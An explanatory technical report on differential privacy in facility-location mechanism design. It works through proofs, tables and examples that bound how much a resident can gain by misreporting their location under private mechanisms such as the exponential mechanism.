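# Approximate truthfulness of differentially private mechanisms: how much an agent can gain by misreporting its location

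## Agents on a line, their reports, and the two properties at issue

Facility location is a standard problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that studies rules for joint decisions when the people affected have private information and may misreport it. A planner wants to build one facility, such as a bus stop, along a street, but does not know where the residents live and has to ask them. Each resident wants the stop close to home and can give a false address.

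Differential privacy comes from a different field, the protection of personal data in statistics. It limits how strongly the published result of a computation may depend on any one person's data. This bears on truthfulness because if one agent's report hardly affects where the facility goes, that agent can gain little by lying. On a line, there are fairly precise answers to how much an agent can still gain and what the planner gives up to keep that gain small.

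### The model

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) puts n agents on the interval from 0 to 1. Each agent has a true location t, which only that agent knows, and sends the planner a report b. The length of the lie is d = |t − b|, which is zero for an honest agent. A mechanism maps the n reports to a placement s, also between 0 and 1. The mechanism may be random, in which case the reports determine a probability distribution from which it draws s.

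An agent's cost is |t − s|, the distance from its true location t to the facility's location s. Its report affects this cost only through s. Agents care only about expected cost, so a facility that is certainly 0.3 away is as good as one that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 away. There are no payments, which rules out the usual approach of charging agents for their influence on the decision.

The length of the street is only a choice of units. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (Fish, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2026) uses an interval of length m, so every distance scales with m. Nissim and his co-authors also allow several facilities, with each agent travelling to the nearest, but all the questions here arise with just one.

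The planner wants a small social cost, which is the sum of the agents' distances to the facility. Dividing it by n gives the average cost. Placing the facility at the median report minimises the social cost, and no agent can gain by lying under this rule, so it is the benchmark later in this report.

### Why an agent would lie

Suppose the planner instead places the facility at the average of the reports. Five agents live at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If they all tell the truth, the facility goes to 0.50, and the agent at 0.2 has to travel 0.30. If that agent reports 0 instead, the average falls to 0.46 and the agent travels only 0.26. A report of −1.3 would bring the facility to 0.2, but the planner accepts only locations between 0 and 1, so the agent's best report is 0.

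This leaves the other agents worse off overall, and the social cost, measured from the true locations, rises from 1.40 to 1.44. The agents at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have the same sort of reason to exaggerate. If all four do so, the reports are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the average returns to 0.50, but only because the example is symmetric. Four of the planner's five reports are now false. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness*, argues that privacy and truthfulness belong together because false data are of little use to whoever collects them and there is not much point in protecting the privacy of a false address.

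### What a lie gains

Take one agent and hold everybody else's report fixed. The gain from a misreport is

gain = (expected |t − s| when the agent reports t) − (expected |t − s| when it reports b).

Both terms measure distance from the true location t, and a positive gain means the agent benefits from misreporting. In the example, the agent gains 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04 by reporting a location 0.2 away from t.

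A mechanism is **exactly truthful** if no misreport has a positive gain, whatever the agent's true location and whatever the others report. Economists also call this strategyproofness. It is a strong property because an agent doesn't need to guess where the others are or whether they are honest. Xiao's definition is equivalent even though it assumes that the other agents are honest, because it must hold for every possible set of true locations and an agent's cost depends only on its own location and the placement.

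A mechanism is **approximately truthful** if no agent can gain more than some small fixed amount by misreporting, whatever the others report. Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, state this condition for utilities between 0 and 1. Their condition becomes the one used here if an agent's utility is 1 − |t − s|. The permitted gain is then a distance, so an allowance of 0.01 is one hundredth of the street.

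The average does fairly well by this weaker standard. Moving one report by d moves the average of n reports by d/n, so an agent who misreports by d gains at most d/n. With a thousand agents and d at most 1, the gain is at most 0.001. So approximate truthfulness does not require privacy or even randomness.

### Differential privacy

Two report lists are neighbours if they differ in one entry: the agents are the same, and one of them has changed its report. A mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring lists x and x′ and every set S of placements,

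Pr[s lands in S, given x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[s lands in S, given x′].

The definition comes from a 2006 conference paper, whose journal version is *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016). Since x and x′ can swap roles, the ratio of the two probabilities always lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The value of ε is a policy choice, not something measured from the data, and a smaller ε means stricter privacy.

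Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, recommends reading e^ε as roughly 1 + ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.1 the approximation gives 1.1 and the true factor is 1.105, so one changed report can make an event about ten per cent more likely. At ε = 1 the guarantee is much weaker, because one changed report can make an event 2.718 times as likely, and the approximation, which gives 2, is no longer accurate.

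| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio, e^ε | 1.105 | 2.718 |
| Smallest probability ratio, e^−ε | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| An event of probability 0.40, after one report changes | 0.362 to 0.442 | 0.147 to 0.779 |
| An observer's 50% belief, after seeing the placement | at most 52.5% | at most 73.1% |

The upper limit of 0.779 comes from the complementary event, because the direct bound of 0.40 × 2.718 is more than 1. The complementary event's probability of 0.60 cannot fall below 0.60 × 0.368 = 0.221, so the original event's probability cannot rise above 1 − 0.221 = 0.779.

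The last row of the table gives the privacy interpretation. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, describe an observer who knows every report but one, thinks two addresses equally likely for the remaining agent, and updates by Bayes' rule on seeing the outcome. The facility's placement can shift the odds between the two addresses by a factor of at most e^ε, so when ε = 0.1 the observer's probability for either address can rise from 50% to no more than 52.5%. This protects agents from people who see where the facility is placed, but not from the planner, who sees all the reports and is assumed to be trustworthy.

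A differentially private mechanism must be random unless it ignores the reports. The definition bounds an event's probability under one report list by a multiple of its probability under any neighbouring list, so an event with probability 0 under one list must have probability 0 under all its neighbours. The average violates this, because it lands on 0.46 with probability 0 under the five honest reports and with probability 1 after the lie. Like every deterministic rule that depends on the reports, it fails for every ε. Its gains from lying are still small, so small gains do not imply differential privacy.

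Differential privacy implies approximate truthfulness, but the converse does not hold. McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that each participant in a private mechanism has little effect on the outcome and so has little incentive to lie. Nissim and colleagues then applied this idea to facility location, where they related an agent's possible gain to the distance between its true and reported locations.

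### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar also introduced the exponential mechanism, a general method for building private mechanisms. It requires a score for every possible outcome, with better outcomes scoring higher. When placing a facility, the natural score for a placement is the negative of its social cost, calculated from the agents' reported locations.

The amount of randomness the recipe must add depends on the score's sensitivity, which is the most that changing one report can alter the score at a fixed placement. On the unit interval the sensitivity is 1, because changing a report from t to b replaces |t − s| in the social cost with |b − s|, and both terms lie between 0 and 1. Because the placement is held fixed, a score can have low sensitivity even when changing a single report moves the best placement a long way, as Nissim and colleagues point out.

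The mechanism then runs as follows.

1. For each possible placement s, add up the distances from s to the reports. This is the social cost of s.
2. Give s the weight exp(−(ε/2) × social cost of s).
3. Divide each weight by the total of all the weights, so that the results are probabilities.
4. Draw the placement at random with these probabilities.

Suppose two agents report 1/4 and 3/4, and the only available sites are the two ends of the street, 0 and 1. The social cost is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1 for site 0 and 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 for site 1. Both sites therefore get the weight e^(−ε/2), which is about 0.607 if ε = 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives each site probability 1/2, whatever the value of ε.

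Now the second agent changes its report from 3/4 to 1/4. Site 0 then has a social cost of 0.5 and site 1 a social cost of 1.5. With ε = 1, the weights are 0.779 and 0.472 and the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the draw slightly favours site 0, which has the lower social cost. The larger of the two probability ratios is 0.50/0.378, or about 1.32, well below the permitted 2.718. With ε = 0.1, the draw is almost even, and site 0 has a probability of 0.513.

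If the facility may go anywhere on the street, the weights become a density and an integral replaces the total in step 3. For the earlier reports of 1/4 and 3/4, every point between them has the same social cost, 0.5, so the density is flat there. Outside that stretch, the social cost rises to 1 at either end of the street, and the density falls. At ε = 0.1, the density at the ends is still 97.5% of its value in the middle, so the placement is close to a uniform draw. With a hundred agents at each of the two points, that ratio drops to about 8%, because the weights depend on the *sum* of the distances, which is now a hundred times larger.

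Step 2 includes the factor ½ because a changed report can affect a placement's probability in two ways. It can multiply the placement's weight by up to e^(ε/2), and it can shrink the total that step 3 divides by, also by a factor of up to e^(ε/2). Together, these changes multiply the probability by at most e^ε, the most that the definition of privacy allows.

### Whose ε?

From here on, the density is proportional to exp(−(ε/2) × social cost). Papers differ on where they put the ½, so anyone comparing figures across them has to convert. The general formulas in Roth, in Pai and Roth, and in Fish and colleagues all divide by twice the sensitivity, which gives the same density when the sensitivity is 1.

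Xiao leaves out the ½ and uses exp(−ε × social cost). His ε is therefore half the ε used here: the mechanism that he labels ε = 0.5 is the one that appears here as ε = 1. Nissim and colleagues write their general formula without the ½ as well, but they then run the mechanism at ε/2, so their privacy parameter agrees with the one here. (Where they treat continuous locations, their formula has lost a minus sign and would, read literally, favour the worst placements. The version for a finite grid of locations has the sign right.)

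The definition of "neighbour" can introduce a second factor of 2. In their journal version, Dwork and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if one is the other plus a single person. Replacing a person then takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so a mechanism that is ε-private in their sense may be only 2ε-private when one agent changes its report. A lie changes a report but not the number of agents, so every ε from here on refers to datasets of the same size that differ in one agent's report.

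## Why a private mechanism leaves little to gain from any lie

McSherry and Talwar observed that private mechanisms give agents little reason to lie, and a few lines of algebra turn this observation into a limit on the gain. With the other reports fixed, the truth and the lie produce two neighbouring lists, so ε-privacy limits how much the two distributions of placements can differ.

The agent's utility from placement s is u(s), which lies between 0 and 1. If the agent cares only about distance, u(s) = 1 − |t − s|, as before, and a gain in expected utility equals the reduction in expected distance.

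### The proof

Suppose the facility has a finite number of possible sites. (On a continuous street, integrals replace the sums.)

1. The expected utility from lying, E[u | lie], is the sum over all sites of u(s) × Pr[s | lie].
2. By ε-privacy, Pr[s | lie] ≤ e^ε × Pr[s | truth] for every site s.
3. Multiply both sides by u(s), which is not negative, and add up over the sites: E[u | lie] ≤ e^ε × E[u | truth].
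4. Subtract E[u | truth] from both sides: gain ≤ (e^ε − 1) × E[u | truth].
5. Utility is never more than 1, so neither is E[u | truth], and therefore gain ≤ e^ε − 1.

This is McSherry and Talwar's theorem. Pai and Roth state it with the simpler bound 2ε, as does *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026), because e^ε − 1 is less than 2ε for ε up to 1. Roth avoids the factor of 2 by applying privacy in the other direction, E[u | truth] ≥ e^−ε × E[u | lie], which limits the gain to at most 1 − e^−ε, and this is less than ε.

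Line 1 assumes that agents judge a lottery by its expected utility. Suppose instead that an agent at 0 judges it by the median distance to the facility. If the agent tells the truth, the facility is at 0 with probability 0.49 and at 1 with probability 0.51. A lie swaps the two probabilities. This swap is compatible with ε = 0.04, but it reduces the median distance from 1 to 0, the whole length of the street.

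Line 3 requires utility to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Kohli and Tschantz (2023), in *Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy*, illustrate this with a survey that publishes a noisy count of political dissidents. One respondent, John, gets into trouble unless the published count is zero. At ε = 1, the probability of a zero is 0.090 if he gives one answer and 0.245 if he gives the other. If avoiding trouble is worth 2 to him and getting into trouble is worth 0, his expected utilities are 0.18 and 0.49, and their ratio is exactly e.

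Scoring peace as 1 and trouble as −1 describes the same preferences, but the expected utilities become −0.82 and −0.51. Line 3 would then require −0.51 to be at most 2.718 × (−0.82) = −2.23, which is false. The difference between the two answers is 0.31 on either scale, so we can add a constant that makes utility non-negative, run the proof, and take the difference.

Line 5 of the proof requires utility to have an upper limit. If the minimum and maximum utility differ by R, we can subtract the minimum, divide by R, apply the proof, and multiply the resulting bound by R. The gain is then at most R × (e^ε − 1), as Kohli and Tschantz also show.

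If R is infinite, no fixed allowance bounds the gain from lying. Suppose an event has probability 0.01 under the truth and 0.01105 under the lie, the most that ε = 0.1 permits, and brings the agent a prize of K. Lying then raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.00105 × K, which is about a thousandth if K is 1 and about 1,050 if K is a million.

Even on an endless street, the distance an agent can expect to save by lying is limited. Distance is non-negative, so line 3 applies to it directly with truth and lie swapped, and the gain is at most (1 − e^−ε) times the distance the agent would expect to travel if it were honest. At ε = 0.1, that is about 9.5% of the honest distance.

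### A sharper constant

The five-line proof uses privacy in only one direction. Using both directions gives a better bound through the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes.

Take any set of placements, and let a be its probability under the lie and b its probability under the truth. (For the next few lines b is a probability and not a report.) Privacy gives a ≤ e^ε × b, and so

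a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) × b.

The placements outside the set have probability 1 − a under the lie and 1 − b under the truth. For them privacy gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε × (1 − a), and so

a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − a).

Adding the two inequalities gives 2(a − b) ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − (a − b)), and solving for a − b gives

a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

This argument appears in *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) reaches the same constant by considering an observer who sees the outcome and has to guess which of two neighbouring lists produced it. Under differential privacy, the sum of the observer's two error rates, one for each list, is at least 2/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.1 this bound is 0.950, while blind guessing gives a sum of 1. The total variation distance is the difference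 between 1 and the smallest sum the observer can achieve, so it is at most 0.050.

The gain from a lie cannot exceed the total variation distance. A lie makes some placements more likely and others less likely. Since utility is between 0 and 1, the liar gains most when its utility is 1 for every placement that becomes more likely and 0 for every placement that becomes less likely. The gain is then the total rise in probability, which is the total variation distance.

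| Upper bound on the gain, for utility between 0 and 1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 0.020 | 0.200 | 2 |
| e^ε − 1 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 1.718 |
| 1 − e^−ε | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| tanh(ε/2) | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.462 |

A utility between 0 and 1 cannot rise by more than 1, so the bound 2ε is useless once ε reaches 0.5, and e^ε − 1 is useless once ε reaches about 0.69. The bound tanh(ε/2) stays below 1 for every ε. When ε is small, it is close to ε/2, a quarter of the usual 2ε. On a street one kilometre long with ε = 0.1, it limits the gain to 50 metres instead of 200.

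No bound smaller than tanh(ε/2) holds for every ε-private mechanism. One example is a planner who has one agent and two sites, 0 and 1, and builds at the site farther from the report with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the two sites' probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Their ratio is e, so the rule is 1-private. An agent at 0 expects to travel 0.731 if it is honest and 0.269 if it reports 1, so it gains 0.462 by lying, which equals tanh(1/2). A smaller bound requires further assumptions about the mechanism or the lie, for example that the reported location is close to the true one.

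### Privacy with a small allowance for failure

Many practical algorithms satisfy a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the bound: Pr[S | lie] ≤ e^ε × Pr[S | truth] + δ for every set S of placements, and the same holds with truth and lie swapped.

The δ in the privacy definition raises the bound on the gain by at most δ. For any level v between 0 and 1, the definition implies that the probability of a placement with utility above v when the agent lies is at most e^ε times the same probability when it tells the truth, plus δ. Averaging these probabilities over v gives the expected utilities, so E[u | lie] ≤ e^ε × E[u | truth] + δ. Since utility is at most 1, the gain is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The sharper bound becomes tanh(ε/2) + 2δ/(e^ε + 1), which is at most tanh(ε/2) + δ.

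It matters that the proof applies the definition to sets of outcomes. Kohli and Tschantz apply it to one outcome at a time, adding δ each time, and end up with δ multiplied by the number of outcomes, which is useless on a street with infinitely many placements. *Differential Privacy* (2014), which proposes an economic method for choosing ε, avoids this by grouping the outcomes that need the extra allowance into one set and applying the definition to that set once, so the allowances add up to at most δ.

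Even when δ is small, somebody can lose all privacy. If the planner picks one of a thousand agents at random and builds at that agent's reported address, the rule satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet it always reveals one address exactly. The limit of 0.001 on what an agent can gain by lying still holds.

### Coalitions

If k agents lie together, we can change their reports one at a time. Each change produces a neighbouring list and multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε, so all k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). Every bound in the table then holds with kε in place of ε. At ε = 0.1, each member can gain at most 0.245 in a coalition of five, 0.462 in a coalition of ten, and 0.762 in a coalition of twenty. Privacy therefore protects against small coalitions, but this protection weakens as they grow, and large ones face hardly any limit. Under (ε, δ)-privacy,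 the bounds also include a δ term that grows with the coalition. For ten agents at ε = 0.1, this term adds 8.8δ to the sharper bound.

McSherry and Talwar apply line 3 of the proof to the sum of the members' utilities. This also covers bribes, because a payment from one member to another does not change the sum.

Exactly truthful rules do not always provide this. If the planner builds at the median report of the five agents at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the facility goes at 0.5 and no agent can gain by lying alone. But if the agent at 0.5 reports 0.8, the facility moves to 0.8. That agent travels 0.3 further, while the agents at 0.8 and 0.9 each save 0.3. These two can compensate the liar in full and still have 0.3 left to share.

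Under a mechanism with ε = 0.1, the same three agents could gain at most 0.15 in total. Only one report changes, so the exponent is ε and not 3ε, and the sum of three utilities has a range of 3, which gives 3 × 0.050. (With only five agents, though, such a mechanism places the facility almost at random.)

### Several decisions from the same reports

Suppose a planner uses one set of reports to place a bus stop with an ε₁-private mechanism and a post office with an ε₂-private one. If the two draws are independent, the probability of any pair of placements is the product of their separate probabilities. One agent's lie multiplies the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂. It therefore multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the pair of placements is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. The same holds if the planner picks the second mechanism after seeing the first placement.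 It also holds for anything the planner computes from the two placements, since an event about the result is also an event about the pair.

Pai and Roth contrast this with exactly truthful rules, which may no longer be truthful when combined. For example, building at the leftmost report is exactly truthful because the facility is already at the leftmost agent's location, and any other agent can only push it further away by lying. Building at the rightmost report is exactly truthful for the same reason. But if the planner builds halfway between these two points, an agent can gain by lying. With agents at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the facility goes to 0.5. If the agent at 0.2 reports 0, the facility goes to 0.4 and the agent gains 0.1. If the planner instead drew the two points from ε-private mechanisms with ε = 0.1, the halfway point would be 0.2-private, and no lie could gain an agent more than tanh(0.1),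 or about 0.1, whichever two mechanisms were used.

That limit happens to equal the gain in the example, so privacy gives no numerical advantage there. But the limit holds for every pair of mechanisms and every way of combining them, and the planner can lower it by choosing a smaller ε.

Adding the parameters is the best possible rule if δ has to stay at zero, as Kairouz and colleagues point out. A tiny δ buys a good deal when there are many decisions. They quote an earlier formula, which they then improve, under which k mechanisms that are each ε-private are together private with parameter

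kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)),

apart from a failure allowance of δ. For a hundred decisions at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 1. With δ set to one in a million, the formula gives 0.54, and the limit on the gain falls from 0.462 to 0.262. Coalitions get no such discount, because k agents who all shift their reports the same way can produce the full factor of e^(kε).

### Any bounded preferences, and no payments

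The proof does not use distance, so the bound holds equally for an agent who wants a bus stop far away because of its noise and for one who would be happy with it near home or near work. The planner does not need to know which kind of agent it has.

Whether the median is truthful depends much more on what agents want. Suppose an agent lives at 0.1, works at 0.9, and cares about the distance to whichever is closer, while two other agents report 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent reports its home, the median is 0.5 and it travels 0.4. If it reports 0.9, the median is 0.9 and it doesn't have to travel.

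Nissim and colleagues recall the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which the only non-trivial rules that are exactly truthful for unrestricted preferences are dictatorial, meaning that one agent always gets its favourite outcome. Payments can make a rule truthful when the planner wants to maximise the sum of the agents' utilities, but the economist Kevin Roberts showed that this method does not extend to other objectives. Differential privacy needs no payments and allows any objective whose score has low sensitivity, but it makes truthfulness only approximate. The guarantee is also weak, because the inequalities still hold with truth and lie swapped, so honesty can never beat a lie by more than the same small amount.

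### Sufficient, but not necessary

A mechanism can keep the gains from lying small without being private, as in the earlier example of the plain average. But the average's d/n limit on those gains holds only for agents who care about distance.

Suppose a facility is placed at the average of the locations reported by a thousand agents on a street. A river crosses the street at 0.5, and an agent at 0.48 wants only to have the facility on its own side. If everyone reports truthfully, the average is 0.5004. By reporting 0 instead, the agent lowers the average by 0.00048, to 0.49992. This puts the facility on the agent's side of the river and raises the agent's utility from 0 to 1. Under a private mechanism with ε = 0.1, no lie could raise the chance of getting the facility on that side by more than 0.05.

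Placing the facility at the average reported location is approximately truthful because a small movement of the facility changes an agent's distance to it only slightly. Differential privacy limits how much one agent's report can change the probability of each outcome, so it limits the gain from lying even when a small movement of the facility would sharply change the agent's utility.

Roth proves that the ratio bound in line 3 holds for *every* non-negative utility function only if the mechanism is ε-private. This is because, for any set of placements, line 3 becomes the definition of privacy for that set when the agent's utility is 1 inside it and 0 outside.

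A small total variation distance is enough to ensure that no agent with utility between 0 and 1 gains more than a fixed amount by lying, and this is a weaker condition than differential privacy. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on privacy for images, notes that a small total variation distance does not prove differential privacy. For example, if the planner builds at a randomly chosen agent's address, one report changes the distribution by at most 1/n in total variation, but the rule is not ε-private for any ε.

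For agents who care only about distance, relying on the general bound can make the facility's placement much less accurate. With a thousand agents, placing the facility at the average of their reports limits each agent's gain from lying to 0.001. To guarantee the same limit using the bound tanh(ε/2), a planner has to set ε = 0.002. At that setting, even if all thousand agents live at 0.5, the exponential mechanism's density at the ends of the street is still 61% of its value in the middle, while the average puts the facility exactly at 0.5.

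## How the bound shrinks with the distance between truth and report

The bounds so far depend on ε but not on the size of the lie. They allow an agent who shifts its address by one metre the same gain as one who claims to live at the other end of the street. For the exponential mechanism, Nissim and colleagues prove a bound that takes the length of the lie into account. Their Lemma 11 states that if ε ≤ 1, then whatever the others report,

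gain ≤ 2ε|t − b| = 2εd.

On a street one kilometre long with ε = 0.1, an agent that misreports its location by 100 metres can gain at most 20 metres, compared with 200 metres under the general bound of 2ε.

### The proof

1. Moving one report by d changes the social cost of any placement by at most d. Only the agent's own term changes, from |t − s| to |b − s|. The direct trip from b to s is no longer than a detour through t, so |b − s| ≤ d + |t − s|, and the same holds with t and b swapped. This is Lemma 8 in the paper.
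2. The weight of each placement is exp(−(ε/2) × social cost), so it changes by a factor of at most e^(εd/2). The normaliser, which is the integral of all the weights, changes by at most the same factor. The density is the weight divided by the normaliser, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(εd).
3. The honest and the false report therefore produce distributions as close as those of an εd-private mechanism. The general bound applies with εd in place of ε, and the gain is at most e^(εd) − 1. This is at most 2εd as long as εd ≤ 1.

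The usual privacy proof for this mechanism differs only in step 1, where it bounds the change in social cost by 1. The condition ε ≤ 1 is needed only at the end, where it ensures that εd ≤ 1 because d is at most 1.

We can avoid this condition by using the bound for distances instead of the one for utilities. With εd in place of ε, that bound limits the gain to (1 − e^(−εd)) times the distance the agent expects to travel if it reports truthfully, which is less than εd times that distance. An agent that expects to travel 0.3 if it reports truthfully can therefore save at most 0.3εd by misreporting.

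### A sign error in the printed proof

Nissim and colleagues' published proof contains a slip. They set the agent's utility to −|t − s|, which is never positive, and multiply the inequality between the two densities by it without reversing the inequality, as a negative factor requires.

The printed line would imply that every lie makes the agent worse off. But the same argument with truth and lie swapped would imply that honesty makes the agent worse off than lying, contradicting the first result.

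Adding 1 to every utility fixes the proof, just as adding a constant did in the survey example. The utilities become 1 − |t − s|, and the three steps above then hold. The gain from misreporting stays the same, so the lemma is correct as stated.

### Several facilities

The lemma also applies when a planner places K facilities and each agent travels to the nearest one. This is useful because truthful placement is much harder with two facilities than with one, where the planner can use the median reported location.

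Only step 1 needs to be checked again. Let r be the facility nearest to t. The distance from b to r is at most d + |t − r|, and the facility nearest to b is no further from b than r is. The agent's term in the social cost therefore still changes by at most d, even if b is closest to a different facility. For example, suppose the facilities are at 0.2 and 0.8. An agent at 0.45 is 0.25 from the nearest facility, the one at 0.2. If it reports 0.6, the nearest facility is the one at 0.8, which is 0.2 away. The report differs from the true location by 0.15, but the agent's term changes by only 0.05.

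In steps 2 and 3, the planner draws a list of K points instead of a single point, and nothing else changes. The argument requires that agents can use whichever facility they like, so that a report affects an agent's cost only through where the facilities are placed.

### A bound eight times smaller

Step 2 is wasteful. It allows the weight and the normaliser to push the density in the same direction by the full factor at every placement. But the normaliser is a single number, so it shifts the logarithm of the density ratio by the same amount everywhere. If Z(t) and Z(b) are the normalisers under the two reports, then

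ln(density under the lie / density under the truth) = (ε/2)(|t − s| − |b − s|) − ln(Z(b)/Z(t)).

As s moves along the street, |t − s| − |b − s| stays between −d and d and the last term stays constant, so the log-ratio stays within an interval of length εd. For an εd-private mechanism in general, the log-ratio could lie anywhere between −εd and εd, an interval twice as long.

Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, introduced this property, which they call bounded range. They wanted to publish rankings such as the most-read articles, and needed a tighter way to add up the privacy loss over many such selections. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, define a mechanism as ε-bounded-range if, for any two neighbouring datasets,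 the log-ratio lies in some interval of length ε. Every such mechanism is ε-private, while an ε-private mechanism is only guaranteed to be 2ε-bounded-range. The exponential mechanism is ε-bounded-range. (Their neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed person, but the normaliser cancels in the same way when one agent changes its report.)

To turn this into a bound on the gain, take any set of placements and let q be its probability under the truth and p its probability under the lie. The ratio p/q cannot exceed the largest density ratio, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) cannot be below the smallest. The odds p/(1 − p) are therefore at most e^(εd) times the odds q/(1 − q). Under this constraint, p − q is largest when the lie raises the odds from e^(−εd/2) to e^(εd/2), and then

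p − q = (e^(εd/2) − 1)/(e^(εd/2) + 1) = tanh(εd/4).

Cohen and Fausti (2023) prove in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* that if the log-ratio of two distributions varies over an interval of length H, their total variation distance is at most tanh(H/4), and that some pairs reach this limit. Setting H = 2ε gives tanh(ε/2), the general bound for ε-private mechanisms.

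Let D be the difference between the agent's largest and smallest possible cost. For an agent at t this is the distance to the farther end of the street, so it is 1/2 for an agent in the middle and 1 for an agent at either end. The gain is at most D times the total variation distance:

gain ≤ D × tanh(εd/4) ≤ Dεd/4.

The bound holds for every ε. If d is the distance between an agent's true and reported locations, the bound is an eighth of 2εd for an agent at the end of the street and a sixteenth for an agent in the middle. An agent that misstates its address by 100 metres at ε = 0.1 can therefore gain at most 2.5 metres.

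| Upper bound on the gain at ε = 1, with D = 1 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(ε/2), which ignores d | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 2εd | 0.020 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| e^(εd) − 1 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.649 | 1.718 |
| tanh(εd/2) | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.245 | 0.462 |
| tanh(εd/4) | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.124 | 0.245 |

At ε = 1, the lemma's bound of 2εd is tighter than the flat bound only when the report is less than about 0.23 from the true location. The bound in the last row is tighter at every distance.

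The bound D × tanh(εd/4) is also the best possible of its kind if the planner may have only a few sites to choose from. Suppose the only sites are 0 and 1, and two agents live at 0.25 and 0.875. If both are honest, the social cost is 1.125 for site 0 and 0.875 for site 1, so at ε = 1 the mechanism picks site 0 with probability 0.469. If the first agent reports 0 instead of 0.25, the two social costs swap and the probability rises by 0.0624, to 0.531. Site 0 is 0.5 closer to this agent than site 1, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.0624 = 0.031. Here D = 0.5 and d = 0.25, so the bound equals the gain exactly.

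The example is close to a coin flip, where a lie can have the most effect. Cohen and Fausti also give a bound for when we know q, the probability that the outcome falls in a given set if the agent reports honestly. A lie can raise this probability by at most q(1 − q)(e^H − 1)/(1 + q(e^H − 1)). With H = εd = 0.1, this is 0.025 for q = 0.5 but only 0.001 for q = 0.01. A lie can therefore raise the probability by much less when the other reports have nearly determined the placement.

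### Which scores have the distance factor

The factor d comes entirely from step 1, so it also applies to any score that changes by at most a constant multiple of d when a report moves by d. Other scores built from distances qualify. Squared distance, which Nissim and colleagues mention as an alternative, shows why the range of a score can matter more than its sensitivity.

The bound D × tanh(εd/4) also holds if the planner adds up squared distances. Moving a report from t to b then changes the score of a placement s by (b − s)² − (t − s)² = (b − t)(b + t − 2s). This change can be almost 2d, so step 2 would give a factor of e^(2εd), with twice the exponent for plain distance. But as s runs from one end of the street to the other, the change varies by exactly 2d, just as it does for plain distance, and any part of the change that is the same for every placement cancels against the normaliser.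 Dong and colleagues recommend calibrating the exponential mechanism by range for this reason. In one of their examples, adding a term that depends only on the data raises a score's sensitivity from 1 to 11 without changing the mechanism.

For scores built from ranks, the privacy guarantee gives only a flat bound, with no factor of d. Recent private versions of the median, such as the one Fish and colleagues propose, score a placement by roughly how many agents lie between it and the median. An agent can change that count by 1 by moving its report a millimetre, from just right of a placement to just left of it, so the sensitivity is 1 however short the move.

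With this rank score, an agent can gain much more than the length of its lie. Suppose three agents live at 0.251, 0.5 and 0.9, the only sites are 0.25 and 0.75, and the planner runs the exponential mechanism at ε = 1. No agent lives at or to the left of 0.25, so that site gets the worst possible loss of 2, while the site at 0.75 gets 1. The mechanism picks 0.25 with probability 0.378. If the first agent reports 0.249, both sites have a loss of 1 and the probability rises to 0.5. The agent gains 0.061 from a lie of 0.002, about thirty times the lie's length. If the planner scored the sites by social cost instead, this lie could gain at most 0.00025.

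On a continuous street, a short lie changes the rank score only on short stretches, so the gain can shrink with d. But ε and d alone don't determine how fast. Fish and colleagues smooth their score by giving each placement the best rank found within a distance α of it (on a street of length 1). The lie's changes to this score, added up along the street, total at most 2d. The total weight is at least α, so the total variation distance is at most εd/α. With α = 0.01 this bound is 100εd, tighter than the flat bound only for very short lies.

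### The average with added noise

If the planner places the facility at the average of n reports, an agent that misreports its location by a distance d gains at most d/n. This limit still holds if the planner adds random noise of any size, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the reports. For each value of the noise, the lie moves the facility by d/n, so the agent's distance to it changes by at most d/n, and so does the expected distance. The limit also holds if the planner moves a facility that lands off the street back to the nearest end, because this never increases the distance between the honest and dishonest placements.

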